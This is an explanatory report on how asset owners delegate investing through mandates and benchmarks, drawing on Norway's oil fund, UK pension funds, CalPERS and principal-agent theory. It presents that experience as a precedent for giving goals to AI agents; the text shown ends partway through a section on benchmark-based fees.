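# Investment mandates and benchmarks as a precedent for delegating goals to AI systems

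## What an investment mandate fixes and what it leaves open

An investment mandate is a set of written terms under which an asset owner hires a separate firm, the external manager, to invest part of a large pool of money. The asset owner is usually a pension fund, a university endowment or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund). The owner uses the mandate to set an objective, a benchmark for measuring results, the investments the manager may hold, limits on risk, reporting duties and a fee. The manager then decides what to buy and sell without asking the owner first.

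An individual manager's mandate follows from the asset owner's investment policy statement, which sets out the owner's objectives, how much risk it will bear and which kinds of asset it may hold. The investment management agreement is the contract that binds the manager. IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, describes it as the overarching legal contract for fees, mandates and other objectives. Owners can draw on a model mandate that the International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, published in 2012. According to the GISD Alliance, a group of investors concerned with sustainable development, the model's sample clauses covered risk, the manager's internal governance, incentives, portfolio turnover and reporting.

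### The parts of a mandate

Suppose a pension fund gives a firm $500 million to invest in small Japanese companies. The mandate might look like this.

| Part | What the pension fund fixes | What the firm still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Beat the benchmark, after fees, over five-year periods | Which companies to study, and what makes one worth buying |
| Benchmark | An index of 1,000 small Japanese companies | Which of the 1,000 to hold, and how far to depart from their index weights |
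| Permitted investments | Shares listed in Japan, plus up to 5% in cash | When to buy and sell, and through which broker |
| Risk limits | No borrowing; no company above 4% of the portfolio | What size to make each holding below the cap |
| Reporting | Full holdings every month, a meeting every quarter | How to reach decisions between reports |
| Fee | 0.6% of assets a year | How much of the fee to spend on research |

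These terms leave the firm a lot of room. At least 95% of the money has to be in shares, with no more than 4% in any one company, so the firm could hold shares in as few as 24 companies or in all 1,000. Those two portfolios could produce very different returns.

Actual portfolios show the same latitude. Norway's finance ministry chose the bond index used as a benchmark for the Government Pension Fund Global, in which the state saves its oil and gas revenue. At the end of 2025, the index contained 19,193 bonds from 2,543 issuers. The fund held 7,600 bonds from 1,618 issuers, selected by its managers, according to Norges Bank's *Key figures*.

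That freedom affects the result more when the owner sets looser limits. In Norway it has mattered little so far. *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2026) attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the capital paid in and the return on the benchmark, which leaves roughly 3% for everything the managers did differently from the index. The Japanese firm with its 24 companies would have far more influence on its results, for better or worse.

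### Goal-only delegation

Hiring a manager on such terms is goal-only delegation. The principal (the party that hands over the task) sets the objective, the budget and the limits, and the agent (the party that takes it on) chooses the means. In the Japanese case, the budget is the $500 million.

The pension fund could have kept more of the decisions for itself by giving the firm instructions for each trade, such as to buy 20,000 shares of a particular company today at no more than 1,500 yen each. The firm would then be little more than a broker. The fund's own staff would have to know small Japanese companies well enough to pick them, which is the knowledge it wanted to hire the firm for.

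The pension fund could also have let the firm choose the goal. The firm would then decide whether to seek growth or safety, over how many years, and perhaps whether to invest in Japan at all. But it is the fund that owes pensions to particular people on roughly known dates. Under goal-only delegation, the owner keeps the decisions that depend on its own obligations and gives the firm those that depend on knowledge of the market.

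People who deploy AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often give the agent an objective, a budget and some limits, and let it choose the steps. Asset owners have delegated this way for decades, under written contracts and with measured results. That experience is why this report treats investment mandates as a precedent.

### Measuring the manager against the benchmark

The benchmark is the index or reference portfolio the owner uses to judge the manager's return and risk. If the Japanese index returns 8% in a year, the pension fund could have earned about 8% by buying the whole index cheaply, so the firm has to do better than 8% to justify its fee.

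Excess return is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's return over the same period. A portfolio that returns 9.5% when the benchmark returns 8% has an excess return of 1.5 percentage points. Excess return can be negative even in a very good year. The Norwegian fund returned 15.11% in 2025, a gain of NOK 2,362 billion, but Norges Bank reported an excess return of -0.28 percentage points.

Tracking error, also called relative volatility, is the standard deviation of excess return, usually stated per year. If a firm's excess returns over four years are +3, −1, +3 and −1 points, the average is 1 point and every year lies 2 points away from it, so the tracking error is 2 points. The name is a little misleading, because a manager who trails the index by exactly one point every year has a tracking error of zero. The measure depends on how much the gap varies, not on its average size. Owners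 commonly cap tracking error, and the Norwegian finance ministry's ceiling, for instance, is an expected 1.25 points.

The information ratio is average excess return divided by tracking error. For the same four years, it is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. It measures how much extra return the owner got for each unit of risk relative to the benchmark. A manager who doubles every departure from the index roughly doubles both numbers, which leaves the ratio about the same, so an owner can use it to compare a bold manager with a cautious one. From 1998 to 2025, the Norwegian fund beat its benchmark by 0.24 percentage points a year with a tracking error of 0.62 percentage points, and Norges Bank puts the ratio at 0.39.

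An owner also uses a benchmark to set out what it wants, before using it to measure performance. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance expresses its investment strategy through the composition of the index, and the fixed split between shares and bonds shows how much risk it thinks the country should take. The same index is then the standard for judging the managers. An owner who picks a poor benchmark therefore misdescribes what it wants and then grades the manager on that misdescription.

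### Why the manager's interests differ

Even a good benchmark does not remove the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the principal when their interests differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does.

The fee in the Japanese mandate gives the firm little reason to pay for extra research, even when the pension fund would benefit. The firm collects 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year. Suppose another $1 million of research would raise the portfolio's return by 0.4 percentage points, or $2 million. The pension fund would want the research done, but the firm would pay the whole $1 million and its annual fee would rise by only 0.6% of $2 million, or $12,000. If the firm skips the research, the pension fund will have trouble finding out, because one year's return reflects luck as well as work.

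That sum leaves out the firm's reputation. A better record attracts other clients, and they may be worth much more than $12,000. Stracca, in *Delegated portfolio management*, a survey of the theory published by the European Central Bank, counts reputation over several periods among the matters that need analysis in this kind of relationship, along with the shape of the fee and the limited liability of managers. (A manager with limited liability shares in gains but does not have to make good the client's losses.)

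FCLTGlobal's *Institutional Investment Mandates*, a guide to writing mandates for long-term investing, attributes the conflict between asset owners and managers to their different stakeholders. The owner's objectives follow from its stakeholders, liabilities and tolerance for risk. The manager answers to other stakeholders, so the goals and incentives of its portfolio managers and business leaders are likely to differ substantially from the owner's. FCLTGlobal regards the result as a classic mismatch of time horizons. On this account, even an honest manager can fail to do what the owner needs.

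### Norway's chain of delegation

The pension fund in the example delegates once, but large owners often delegate several times. Norway publishes the documents at nearly every step.

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, is at the top of the fund's chain of authority. It passed the Government Pension Fund Act and made the finance ministry responsible for the fund. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model*, decisions that matter for the fund's level of risk must go to the Storting before they take effect. The main such decision is how much of the benchmark is in equities, now 70%.

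Norway's Ministry of Finance deposits the money in the Government Pension Fund Global with Norges Bank, the central bank, which invests it in the bank's own name. The ministry sets the terms in *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), the mandate for managing the fund, last amended in November 2025. The bank must seek the highest possible return after costs, within the mandate's limits. The ministry fixes the benchmark at 70% equities and 30% bonds, and the bank makes its investment decisions independently of the ministry. In its 2026 report to parliament, the ministry justifies this independence on the grounds that choosing investments takes detailed knowledge of companies and markets, and that politicians should stay at arm's length from individual choices.

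Norges Bank's Executive Board delegates management of the fund to the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the bank's investment arm. The board's mandate, *Investment Mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, restates the objective and adds its own limits. If it conflicts with the ministry's mandate, the ministry's prevails. The chief executive then delegates to NBIM's leaders, who issue further mandates within their own areas (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Governance structure*).

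The board requires a formal mandate for every portfolio, including those that NBIM's employees run, and each mandate must specify at least the permitted investments and the risk limits. At the end of 2025 there were 281 mandates for equities and bonds, 170 of them held inside NBIM and the rest by external managers. Everyone in the middle of the chain of delegation is an agent to the level above and a principal to the level below.

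The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* notes that the rules necessarily become more detailed further down the chain of delegation. For example, the ministry requires the board to limit how much of the fund a single external manager may run, but leaves the figure to the board, which chose 0.5%. On a fund of NOK 21,268 billion, that is about NOK 106 billion, roughly ten times what the average external manager ran at the end of 2025.

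External firms are the last link in the chain of delegation. *External mandates*, from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), reports that 103 organisations managed NOK 1,062 billion, or 5.0% of the fund, under 111 mandates at the end of 2025. NBIM awarded 14 mandates and ended 17 during the year. It hires external managers where success depends on close knowledge of companies and local conditions, mostly in emerging markets and among small companies in developed markets. With few exceptions, each of these mandates covers one country, and the manager works there. Terms vary with the task. Some managers with European or sector mandates are allowed to sell more of a share than the benchmark contains, in effect betting that its price will fall, but only if the fund itself owns that share.

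New mandates can start small by the fund's standards. Hedgeweek's *NBIM expands hedge fund allocation with focus on long-short equity strategies* reports initial allocations of $150 million to $500 million for managers who may bet on share prices falling as well as rising.

NBIM gives these firms wide discretion over the portfolio but very little over the money itself. The assets stay in separate accounts in Norges Bank's name, and NBIM can see the trading every day. NBIM can also end a mandate with immediate effect, in which case the manager loses its authority to trade but has no assets to return.

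Some parts of the chain involve approving specific deals as well as setting goals. The board wants to approve each purchase of unlisted real estate or renewable energy infrastructure above $2.5 billion, and each stake above $500 million in a company preparing to list on an exchange. Norges Bank also sends the board any unusual real estate or infrastructure deal, whatever its size.

The bank also advises on the goal. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance requires the bank's Executive Board to advise it, when asked, on investment strategy and on changes the mandate needs, and the bank may also offer such advice unasked. The people who will invest under a benchmark know a great deal about its faults, but they also stand to gain from an easier one. The ministry therefore requires the staff who prepare the advice to be independent of any person or investment unit whose results it could affect, and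 the ministry makes the decision itself.

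## Deciding which decisions to hand over

Norway's finance ministry chooses the benchmark and leaves the investing to Norges Bank. Other owners divide the decisions differently. There are several decisions between setting a fund's purpose and buying a particular share, and an owner can keep or delegate each one. Suppose the pension fund with the Japanese mandate has $10 billion in total.

| Decision | In the example | Why keep it | Why hand it over |
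|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay pensions to 80,000 people | The fund knows whom it owes and who must cover a shortfall | Very little reason |
| Risk | How large a loss the employer could make good | It depends on the employer's finances | Advisers can estimate losses better |
| Split between asset classes | 60% shares, 40% bonds | It affects the result more than any one manager does | It takes forecasts of risk and return |
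| Temporary shifts between classes | Sell some shares when they look expensive | Managers have shown little skill at it | Markets move faster than boards meet |
| Choice of managers | Hire the Japanese firm | An agent may favour its own products | Searching and comparing takes staff |
| Choice of securities | Which of the 1,000 companies to hold | It saves the manager's fee | It takes close knowledge of companies |

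If shares fall 40% while bonds hold their value, the fund loses $2.4 billion with 60% in shares and $3 billion with 75%. If the Japanese firm also trails its index by 10 points, a very bad result, that costs the fund another $50 million. The employer or the members have to make up the loss, which is a good reason to leave the split between shares and bonds with people who answer to them.

But keeping a decision costs money. A team that can set strategy and pick managers might cost $5 million a year, which is 0.05% of a $10 billion fund but 2.5% of a $200 million one. The small fund would spend much of its return on salaries.

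### Britain's move away from the balanced manager

In 1984 nearly every British pension fund used balanced mandates. A balanced manager can invest in every asset class the fund permits and move money between them within limits. A specialist manager covers one class, such as UK shares, and mainly decides which securities to hold. In *Decentralization in Pension Fund Management*, Blake, Rossi and colleagues (2015) followed 2,385 funds from March 1984 to March 2004, during which balanced mandates fell from about 99% of the UK share mandates in the sample to about 12%.

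Specialists picked up only part of that business, holding 25% of the mandates by 2004. Another 63% were multi-asset, covering several asset classes but not all. An earlier draft of the study, *Pension Fund Performance and Risk-Taking Under Decentralized Investment Management* (Blake, Timmermann and colleagues, 2009), found that multi-asset managers resembled balanced managers more than they resembled specialists. Funds therefore moved away from general mandates less than the fall to 12% suggests.

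Under all these mandates, the fund itself set the long-run split between asset classes, usually with a consultant's guidance. It took back the balanced manager's freedom to depart from that split temporarily.

To see whether specialists did better, the researchers broke each portfolio's return into parts. For UK shares they fitted this equation:

r = α + β₁m + β₂s + β₃v + β₄p + β₅m² + ε

Here r is the portfolio's return above Treasury bills, before fees, and m is the market's return above bills. The terms s, v and p are the extra returns on small companies, cheap companies and shares that have recently done well, and ε is noise. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, which the researchers attribute to the choice of securities. The coefficient β₅ measures timing. A manager who holds more shares before a big rise and fewer before a big fall does unusually well whenever m is far from zero, so β₅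 is positive.

The average alphas, in percent a year before fees, were as follows.

| | Specialist, 1984–94 | Balanced, 1984–94 | Specialist, 1994–2004 | Balanced, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK shares | 0.31 | −0.43 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| UK bonds | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| International shares | 3.39 | 0.85 | 1.97 | 0.90 |

Specialists led in five of the six comparisons. Blake and colleagues write that specialists led in all six, but in their own figures balanced managers were very slightly ahead in UK bonds in the first decade. The specialists' lead in UK shares shrank from 0.74 points to 0.24.

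Fees do not appear to cancel out the specialists' advantage. The dataset did not include fees, so the researchers estimated them from the same firms' retail products and a survey of institutional fees. In international shares, specialists charged an estimated 0.48% a year and balanced managers 0.32%, which would reduce the specialists' lead in the second decade from 1.07 percentage points to 0.91. In UK shares, the two charged almost the same.

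The researchers found little sign of timing skill under any kind of mandate, so the funds' decision to withdraw a freedom that had earned them little looks sensible. But the test is indirect, because it measures timing within each asset class, whereas the balanced manager's special freedom was to move money between classes. Mandates were also not assigned at random, and the funds that hired specialists may have been better at choosing firms.

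Many funds also began to hire several firms within one asset class. Large funds did this most, partly because their trades move prices against them. Size reduced returns only slightly. Among UK share portfolios run by balanced managers, one ten times as large as another earned about 0.16 percentage points less a year.

Adding managers improved risk more than it improved returns. The variance of returns (the square of their standard deviation) was about 10% lower on average in funds with several managers. Hiring several firms also reduced the loss from choosing one bad one. Among specialists in international shares, alphas had a standard deviation of 6.7 points in single-manager funds and 3.5 points in funds with several managers.

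The results on returns depend on the method. In one analysis, moving from one specialist to two in UK bonds was associated with annual returns 0.52 percentage points higher. Another analysis, which subtracted each firm's average skill, showed no gain from adding managers.

Blake and colleagues interpret the lower variance as a sign that funds cut each manager's risk allowance, because managers who do not coordinate can leave the whole fund poorly diversified. They may be right, but the data cover returns, not risk limits, and spreading money across several firms would lower the variance anyway.

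### Handing over the strategy as well

An owner that hires specialists has more work to do, because it has to divide the money, find a firm for each part and monitor them all. A fund with a few part-time trustees may prefer an outsourced chief investment officer, a firm that sets the investment strategy and carries it out, often by hiring other managers. In Britain, such a firm is usually called a fiduciary manager.

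In *The Outsourced Chief Investment Officer Model of Management and the Principal-Agent Problem*, Clark and Urwin trace interest in the model partly to the global financial crisis, which shook confidence in the older arrangement, where a board coordinates many managers through separate contracts. A single contract saves the fund the cost of searching for each service, and the outsourced firm can act immediately instead of waiting for the next board meeting. Small and mid-sized funds gain most, because they cannot spread the cost of expert staff over enough money. In their account, the board is still responsible for the fund's mission, its benchmarks and the broad framework for strategy.

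Small owners can pay heavily for handing over the choice of managers. Andonov's *Delegated Investment Management in Alternative Assets* covers 1,149 institutional investors between 1991 and 2017. They delegated 90% of their money in private equity, real estate and other alternative assets. The smaller investors relied more on funds of funds, which choose managers for the client and add a second layer of fees. In private equity, funds of funds cost 2.32 percentage points more than hiring managers directly, after allowing for the size of the investment. In real estate, they returned 1.57 percentage points a year less than managers the investor hired directly.

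Many small funds could not build a skilled team, so Andonov does not conclude that they should do the work themselves. They could instead buy index funds of listed shares, which would leave far less to delegate.

An outsourced chief investment officer also makes the principal-agent problem harder, because the officer chooses the strategy, runs it and supplies much of what the board knows about it. The Japanese firm, by contrast, has to beat an index that the pension fund chose.

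Clark and Urwin argue that a board needs expertise even more than information, because an expert board can work out what information it is missing and pay for it. A board that gets full reports but cannot interpret them is in a losing position, and they think such boards are becoming more common, though they give no count. They consider a board with neither to be the captive of its provider.

Their remedy is an investment committee with real expertise, or an adviser wholly independent of the provider. Either way, the fund pays for some of the knowledge it had hoped to do without. Small funds also have little bargaining power, since providers tend to offer them a standard contract to take or leave. Some providers have their own products to sell. Others grew out of consulting firms, and a consultant that also offers fiduciary management stands to gain when its client delegates more.

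British rules cover both services. The Competition and Markets Authority imposed them in December 2019 to remedy weak competition, and The Pensions Regulator took over monitoring them in October 2022. According to The Pensions Regulator, trustees must hold a competitive tender when they appoint fiduciary managers for 20% or more of a scheme's assets. They must also set strategic objectives for any investment consultant they use, a duty that the regulator's *Set objectives for your investment consultant* (2022) explains.

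Such objectives amount to a mandate for advice. Trustees might ask for a strategy that closes the scheme's deficit by 2035 without raising the employer's contributions, and then judge the consultant on whether the advice helped achieve this. The rules require trustees to state a goal and compare providers, but they cannot give trustees the knowledge to tell whether a goal the consultant helped draft is a good one.

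### One reference portfolio for the whole fund

Some of the largest owners let their own staff decide the split between asset classes. Traditionally, a board sets a target for each class, say 40% in listed shares and 15% in private equity, with a benchmark for each. The private equity team then tries to beat the private equity benchmark, even if the fund would be better off with less private equity. Under a total portfolio approach, the board sets one reference portfolio of shares and bonds and a limit on how far the real fund may depart from it. The staff decide which classes to hold and how much of each.

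CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, switched to this approach on 1 July 2026, when it had $637.1 billion (CalPERS, 2026). Its chief investment officer, Stephen Gilmore, had overseen a similar system at New Zealand's sovereign fund. Preqin (2026) reports that the board approved the switch unanimously and that some of the largest funds in Singapore, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Canada also favour the approach.

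In CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), the staff gave the board three reference portfolios to choose from.

| Shares/bonds | Expected return | Volatility | Loss on $500 billion in a repeat of 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 6.8% | 11.9% | $199 billion |
| 75/25 | 6.9% | 12.7% | $213 billion |
| 80/20 | 7.0% | 13.5% | $226 billion |

The board chose 75/25, as the staff had recommended. The choice affects how much employers and workers pay in. With 70/30, the staff would have lowered the assumed return that CalPERS uses to calculate contributions, from 6.8% to 6.7%, and near-term contributions would have risen.

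According to CalPERS's *Reference Portfolio Benchmark Transition* (2026), the 75% follows a customised FTSE index of global shares that omits the investments CalPERS excludes, and the 25% follows a Bloomberg index of US Treasury bonds. The combined benchmark replaces eleven others.

The limit on departures is 4 percentage points of "active risk", which is roughly the tracking error a model predicts for the whole fund. If the model is right and the fund uses the full limit, its return should be within 4 points of the reference portfolio's in about two years out of three, after allowing for any average difference between the two. On $637 billion, 4 points is about $25 billion. Norway's ceiling of 1.25 points is less than a third as high. If staff exceed the limit, CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026) requires them to notify the board's investment committee,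 explain the cause and discuss what to do. It does not require them to sell anything.

In its November 2025 board paper, CalPERS said the new approach needs no more discretion than its staff already had, but when it announced the vote, it said they would have more flexibility.

Both accounts are defensible. The staff calculated that the old ranges and other leeway allowed about 450 basis points of active risk, so the new limit is slightly tighter. But the fund was using only about 230, and the staff expect to use between 250 and 350. They can also take that risk in any mix of asset classes, which the board's targets used to constrain. *Total Fund Policy Review* (Deming, 2026) lists the rules on individual deals as unchanged and keeps the limit on total borrowing at 20%.

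### Authority over the goal and influence on it

In this record, cost and scale do not steadily push owners to hand over more decisions. As British funds grew, they bought narrower services and kept control of the long-run split between asset classes. Small funds that hire an outsourced chief investment officer hand over much of the strategy because they cannot afford to run it themselves. CalPERS could afford to, but it still let its staff decide the split, in the hope of better returns. According to its board paper, the change was not expected to affect the budget.

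In all three cases the owner formally kept the decisions about the fund's purpose and broad level of risk, partly because of the law. Clark and Urwin note that in most jurisdictions a client that outsources its strategy still has a legal duty to oversee the provider. Competition is also weaker than in most businesses. Members of a traditional pension scheme mostly cannot move to a rival, so a board does not lose them by delegating more slowly than others. The record therefore offers little evidence of what owners would do under strong competitive pressure.

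Someone without the formal authority to make a decision can still have a great deal of influence over the result. In British pension schemes, the trustees make the decisions by law, and they must consider the employer's views but don't have to follow them. But the employer must cover any shortfall, and Blake and colleagues think it would be unusual for trustees to disregard the employer completely. Consultants have no vote either, yet they usually guide the split between asset classes.

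The CalPERS staff had this kind of influence over the board's choice. They picked the three portfolios, supplied the risk estimates, recommended one portfolio and proposed the 400-point limit. CalPERS's *Review of the Investment Committee Delegation* (2026) shows that senior investment staff also proposed the changes to the resolution that sets out the committee's delegated powers. A unanimous vote for the staff's proposal does not by itself show whether the board deferred to them or found the proposal convincing.

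The board appears to have done more than sign off on the policy. After it commented in March 2026, the staff added the sustainability of the pension system to the fund's objective and agreed to produce some reports more often. The revised policy also gave the outside consultants Wilshire and Meketa a larger role in checking the risk model and how the staff build the portfolio, which gives the board a second opinion on the number it uses to limit its staff.

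Influence can also come from firms with something to sell. CalPERS left hedge funds in 2014 to reduce complexity and cost. According to Hedgeweek's *CalPERS considers hedge fund return 12 years after high-profile exit*, a CalPERS deputy chief investment officer is leading a review of whether to go back, and Goldman Sachs has put the case for hedge funds to CalPERS. CalPERS has made no decision. Because CalPERS compares its returns with the reference portfolio after all costs, the new benchmark would reflect the cost of going back, but neither the benchmark nor the limit on active risk would reflect the added complexity.

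## Choosing a benchmark and foreseeing how it will be used

An owner needs a benchmark to judge the results of whatever decisions it delegates. The benchmark has to measure the manager's work fairly, and the owner has to foresee what the manager will do once pay and reputation depend on beating it. Published standards deal mainly with fairness. Economists have studied the manager's response since the early 1990s and still disagree about whether owners should tie pay to benchmarks at all.

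### What makes a benchmark usable

CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Benchmarks for Asset Owners* (2023) lists eight qualities of a valid benchmark. The institute is a professional body for investment analysts, and the statement is part of its code for reporting investment results. For an owner hiring a manager, the most important qualities are that the owner could invest in the benchmark directly, that everyone knows it in advance and that it matches the manager's field.

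The Japanese index gives the pension fund a real alternative to compare the firm with, unlike a target such as inflation plus 5%. If small Japanese shares fell 20% in a year, the firm would miss that target no matter how well it chose shares, and if they rose 30%, it would probably beat the target no matter how badly it chose. The pension fund can still use such a target to check whether it is earning enough to pay its pensions.

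Choosing the benchmark in advance stops anyone from waiting until the year is over and picking an index the firm happened to beat. Later changes raise the same concern. CFA Institute advises owners, in most cases, to change a benchmark only for future periods. It treats a change meant mainly to make the benchmark easier to beat as a violation of the spirit of its standards.

Small details of an index can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the Japanese index returns 8%, of which 2 points are dividends. A version that counts only share prices would show 6%, and a firm that just held the index would appear to have earned $10 million of excess return on its $500 million. The code therefore requires benchmarks that include income. Including more companies makes an index represent the market better, but the smallest companies may trade so rarely that nobody could buy the whole index at the published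 prices.

Where no good index exists, as in private equity, owners often compare a manager with the median of similar funds. Funds choose whether to report their results to these peer groups, and failed funds often drop out of the history, which tends to overstate the median. Some funds in the group are closed to new investors, so the owner could not have invested in them. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* adds that, unlike with an index, the managers' own effort and choices affect the peer benchmark's return.

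Many asset owners use more than one benchmark. In CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Asset Owner Performance Survey Report* (2024), 41% of respondents did, and some had as many as five for the fund as a whole. A second benchmark can be used to check something else, such as whether the fund is meeting its obligations. It also gives whoever writes the report a choice of comparisons.

### Why the manager treats the benchmark as riskless

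A benchmark can have all these qualities and still lead a manager to a portfolio that the owner would never choose. Roll described this problem in *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992). Employees of Norges Bank Investment Management, which itself has a benchmark to beat, explain it with a simple model in their literature review, *Portfolio Delegation and the Effects of Benchmarks* (2020).

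The owner in the model wants a high total return and dislikes variance in it. The manager's pay depends on excess return, so the manager wants a high excess return and dislikes variance in that. To isolate the effect of the benchmark, suppose that both know the same facts about the market and are equally cautious. Each maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance,

where γ measures risk aversion. For the owner, both terms refer to the portfolio's total return. For the manager, both refer to its excess return.

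The owner's safest choice is the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of assets whose return varies least, while the manager's is the benchmark. A manager who holds the benchmark exactly has an excess return of zero every year, even if markets halve, so for the manager it works like a risk-free asset.

From these different starting points, both move money towards assets with higher expected returns, and they make exactly the same move:

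owner's portfolio = minimum-variance portfolio + tilt

manager's portfolio = benchmark + tilt

The tilt is a set of purchases and sales that add up to zero. When the assets are uncorrelated, the tilt towards asset i is

tᵢ = (μᵢ − m) / (γσᵢ²)

where μᵢ is the asset's expected return, σᵢ is its volatility and m is the expected return on the minimum-variance portfolio.

The two tilts match because both parties weigh the tilt's return against the tilt's own variance. The manager does this because the manager's excess return comes entirely from the tilt. The owner's total variance also includes the covariance between the tilt and the minimum-variance portfolio, but this covariance is zero. If a small shift of money were correlated with that portfolio, making the shift or its opposite would lower the variance, so the portfolio would not have had the minimum variance.

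The review's example has three uncorrelated assets, a risk aversion of 5 and a benchmark of 60% equities and 40% bonds. The formulas give these weights.

| | Expected return | Volatility | Minimum-variance portfolio | Tilt | Owner's choice | Benchmark | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 5% | 15% | 18% | +21 | 39% | 60% | 81% |
| Bonds | 1.5% | 8% | 62% | −35 | 27% | 40% | 5% |
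| Real estate | 4% | 14% | 20% | +14 | 34% | 0% | 14% |

The minimum-variance portfolio has an expected return of 2.62%, so the tilt towards equities is (0.05 − 0.0262) / (5 × 0.15²), or about 21 percentage points. The owner adds this to a starting weight of 18%, and the manager adds it to a starting weight of 60%.

| | Owner's choice | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 3.7% | 4.7% |
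| Volatility | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Return per unit of total risk | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Expected excess return | 0.11 points | 1.09 points |
| Tracking error | 5.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Information ratio | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The manager's portfolio has a much higher information ratio but a lower return per unit of total risk. An owner who looked only at the information ratio would think its own best portfolio was nearly worthless. Norges Bank Investment Management reports Sharpe ratios (return above cash, divided by volatility) of 0.35 for the owner's choice and 0.30 for the manager's, which match the table if cash earns 1%.

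The gap arises because the manager's pay reflects only part of the risk that the manager adds. The variance of the portfolio's return is 0.0152, which is 0.0061 higher than the benchmark's 0.0091, but the variance of excess return is only 0.0022. Most of the increase comes from adding equities to a portfolio that is already 60% equities, and the owner alone bears that part. The manager also has little reason to buy much real estate, because diversifying the benchmark's own risk does not improve excess return.

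The exact weights depend on the model, in which the manager can buy and sell freely. The manager would still start from the benchmark under other assumptions about preferences, because holding it carries no relative risk. A very cautious manager would barely depart from it, which is one source of closet indexing.

### Choosing a benchmark to offset the manager's behaviour

The owner might try to solve the problem by using its own ideal portfolio as the benchmark, which in the example is 39% equities, 27% bonds and 34% real estate. The manager would add the same tilt as before and end up with about 60% in equities, minus 8% in bonds and 48% in real estate. To hold a negative amount of bonds, the manager would borrow bonds and sell them.

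To get its ideal portfolio, the owner has to subtract the tilt in advance:

benchmark = owner's ideal portfolio − manager's expected tilt

In this example, that gives the minimum-variance portfolio, with 62% in bonds. A benchmark that produces the right portfolio can therefore look very different from it. In this model, an owner can use a single index both to express what it wants and to judge the manager, as Norway does, only if the manager's tilt is small. Norway's managers stay close to their index, so the conflict between the two uses probably does little harm there, but it can do more when an owner gives managers more freedom.

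To make the correction, the owner also has to know the manager's risk aversion accurately. A manager with a risk aversion of 10 would tilt half as far as one with a risk aversion of 5, so the right benchmark would be 28% equities, 45% bonds and 27% real estate. If the owner used that benchmark and the manager's risk aversion turned out to be 5, the portfolio would have 49% in equities and 9% in bonds, instead of the 39% and 27% the owner wanted.

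Private information makes the correction harder still, because an owner who could predict a better-informed manager's tilt would have little need for the manager. Norges Bank Investment Management simulated a manager with a signal worth about 2 percentage points of return a year. An owner who had the signal could reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.45. An owner who instead relied on the manager, measured against the 60/40 benchmark, got 0.37, only slightly better than the 0.35 it could reach alone without the signal.

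### The case against paying for excess return

Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, made the strongest theoretical case against benchmarks in managers' pay. They concluded that when managers know more than their clients, the usual contracts neither share risk well nor give the client the best portfolio. They also found that a benchmark does not make managers work harder or help clients screen out managers who know nothing.

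The manager can offset a higher rate of pay per point of excess return by taking smaller positions, which explains the surprising claim that a higher rate doesn't encourage more research. Suppose a manager receives $10,000 for each point of excess return and takes positions that will earn either +4 or −2 points. The pay is then +$40,000 or −$20,000. If the client doubles the rate to $20,000, the manager can halve every position, earn +2 or −1 points, and receive the same amounts. A manager who liked the original gamble best will do that. Better research is worth no more to the manager than before, so the manager does no more of it, and the client's portfolio reflects less of what the manager knows.

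Admati and Pfleiderer's alternative was to pay the manager a share of the portfolio's total return. In a Stanford article on the research, Buell (1996) reports that Pfleiderer illustrated the idea with a contractor who agrees to build a house for a fixed price, then skimps on the panelling when wood becomes expensive. If the contractor had to build an identical house for himself, he would make each decision as the client would. Requiring this of builders is impractical, but a manager who owns a share of the portfolio has much the same incentive.

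According to Buell, two economists estimated that distortions from benchmarks could destroy 20% to 50% of the value of a manager's information. The estimate comes from theory, not from the records of actual funds.

The argument about effort depends on the manager being free to resize every position, but real mandates restrict that freedom. If the Japanese firm wanted to put 10% in one company but had to stop at 4%, a higher rate of pay would not necessarily make it buy less, and could therefore make research more valuable to it. Norges Bank Investment Management cites several studies in which such trading restrictions make benchmarks useful, and others in which benchmarks help when pay cannot fall below zero.

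The argument about portfolios assumes that investors have constant absolute risk aversion, which means they put the same number of dollars into stocks whether they have $1 billion or $10 billion. Under that assumption, the client can correct for a manager's appetite for risk without a benchmark, by changing the manager's share of the total return. The smaller the manager's share of each dollar gained or lost, the more the manager will invest in stocks.

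### Using a benchmark to correct the manager's appetite for risk

*Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2022) replaced that assumption with constant relative risk aversion, under which an investor keeps the same fraction of its wealth in shares as it grows richer. This seems a better description of a pension fund, which normally sets its strategy in percentages.

It also takes away the client's other means of control. A manager who receives 1% of the final portfolio will put the same percentage of it in shares as one who receives 2%, so changing the manager's portion of the total return no longer changes the risk. If the manager is more cautious than the client, the client needs another way to increase the risk, and a benchmark can provide it.

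Suppose the owner has a risk aversion of 2.5 and the manager has 5. The manager learns privately whether the outlook for shares is good or poor, and in either case holds half as much in shares as the owner would want. The owner adds a benchmark made up entirely of shares, with a fee that rises when the manager beats it and falls equally when the manager trails it. Each dollar of return above the benchmark earns the manager a quarter as much as a dollar of total return in the light version, and the same amount in the heavy version. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2020), an earlier draft, gives a formula for the manager's portfolio that produces these initial holdings.

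| Outlook | Owner's ideal holding of shares | Manager without a benchmark | Light benchmark fee | Heavy benchmark fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| Poor | 20% | 10% | 28% | 55% |

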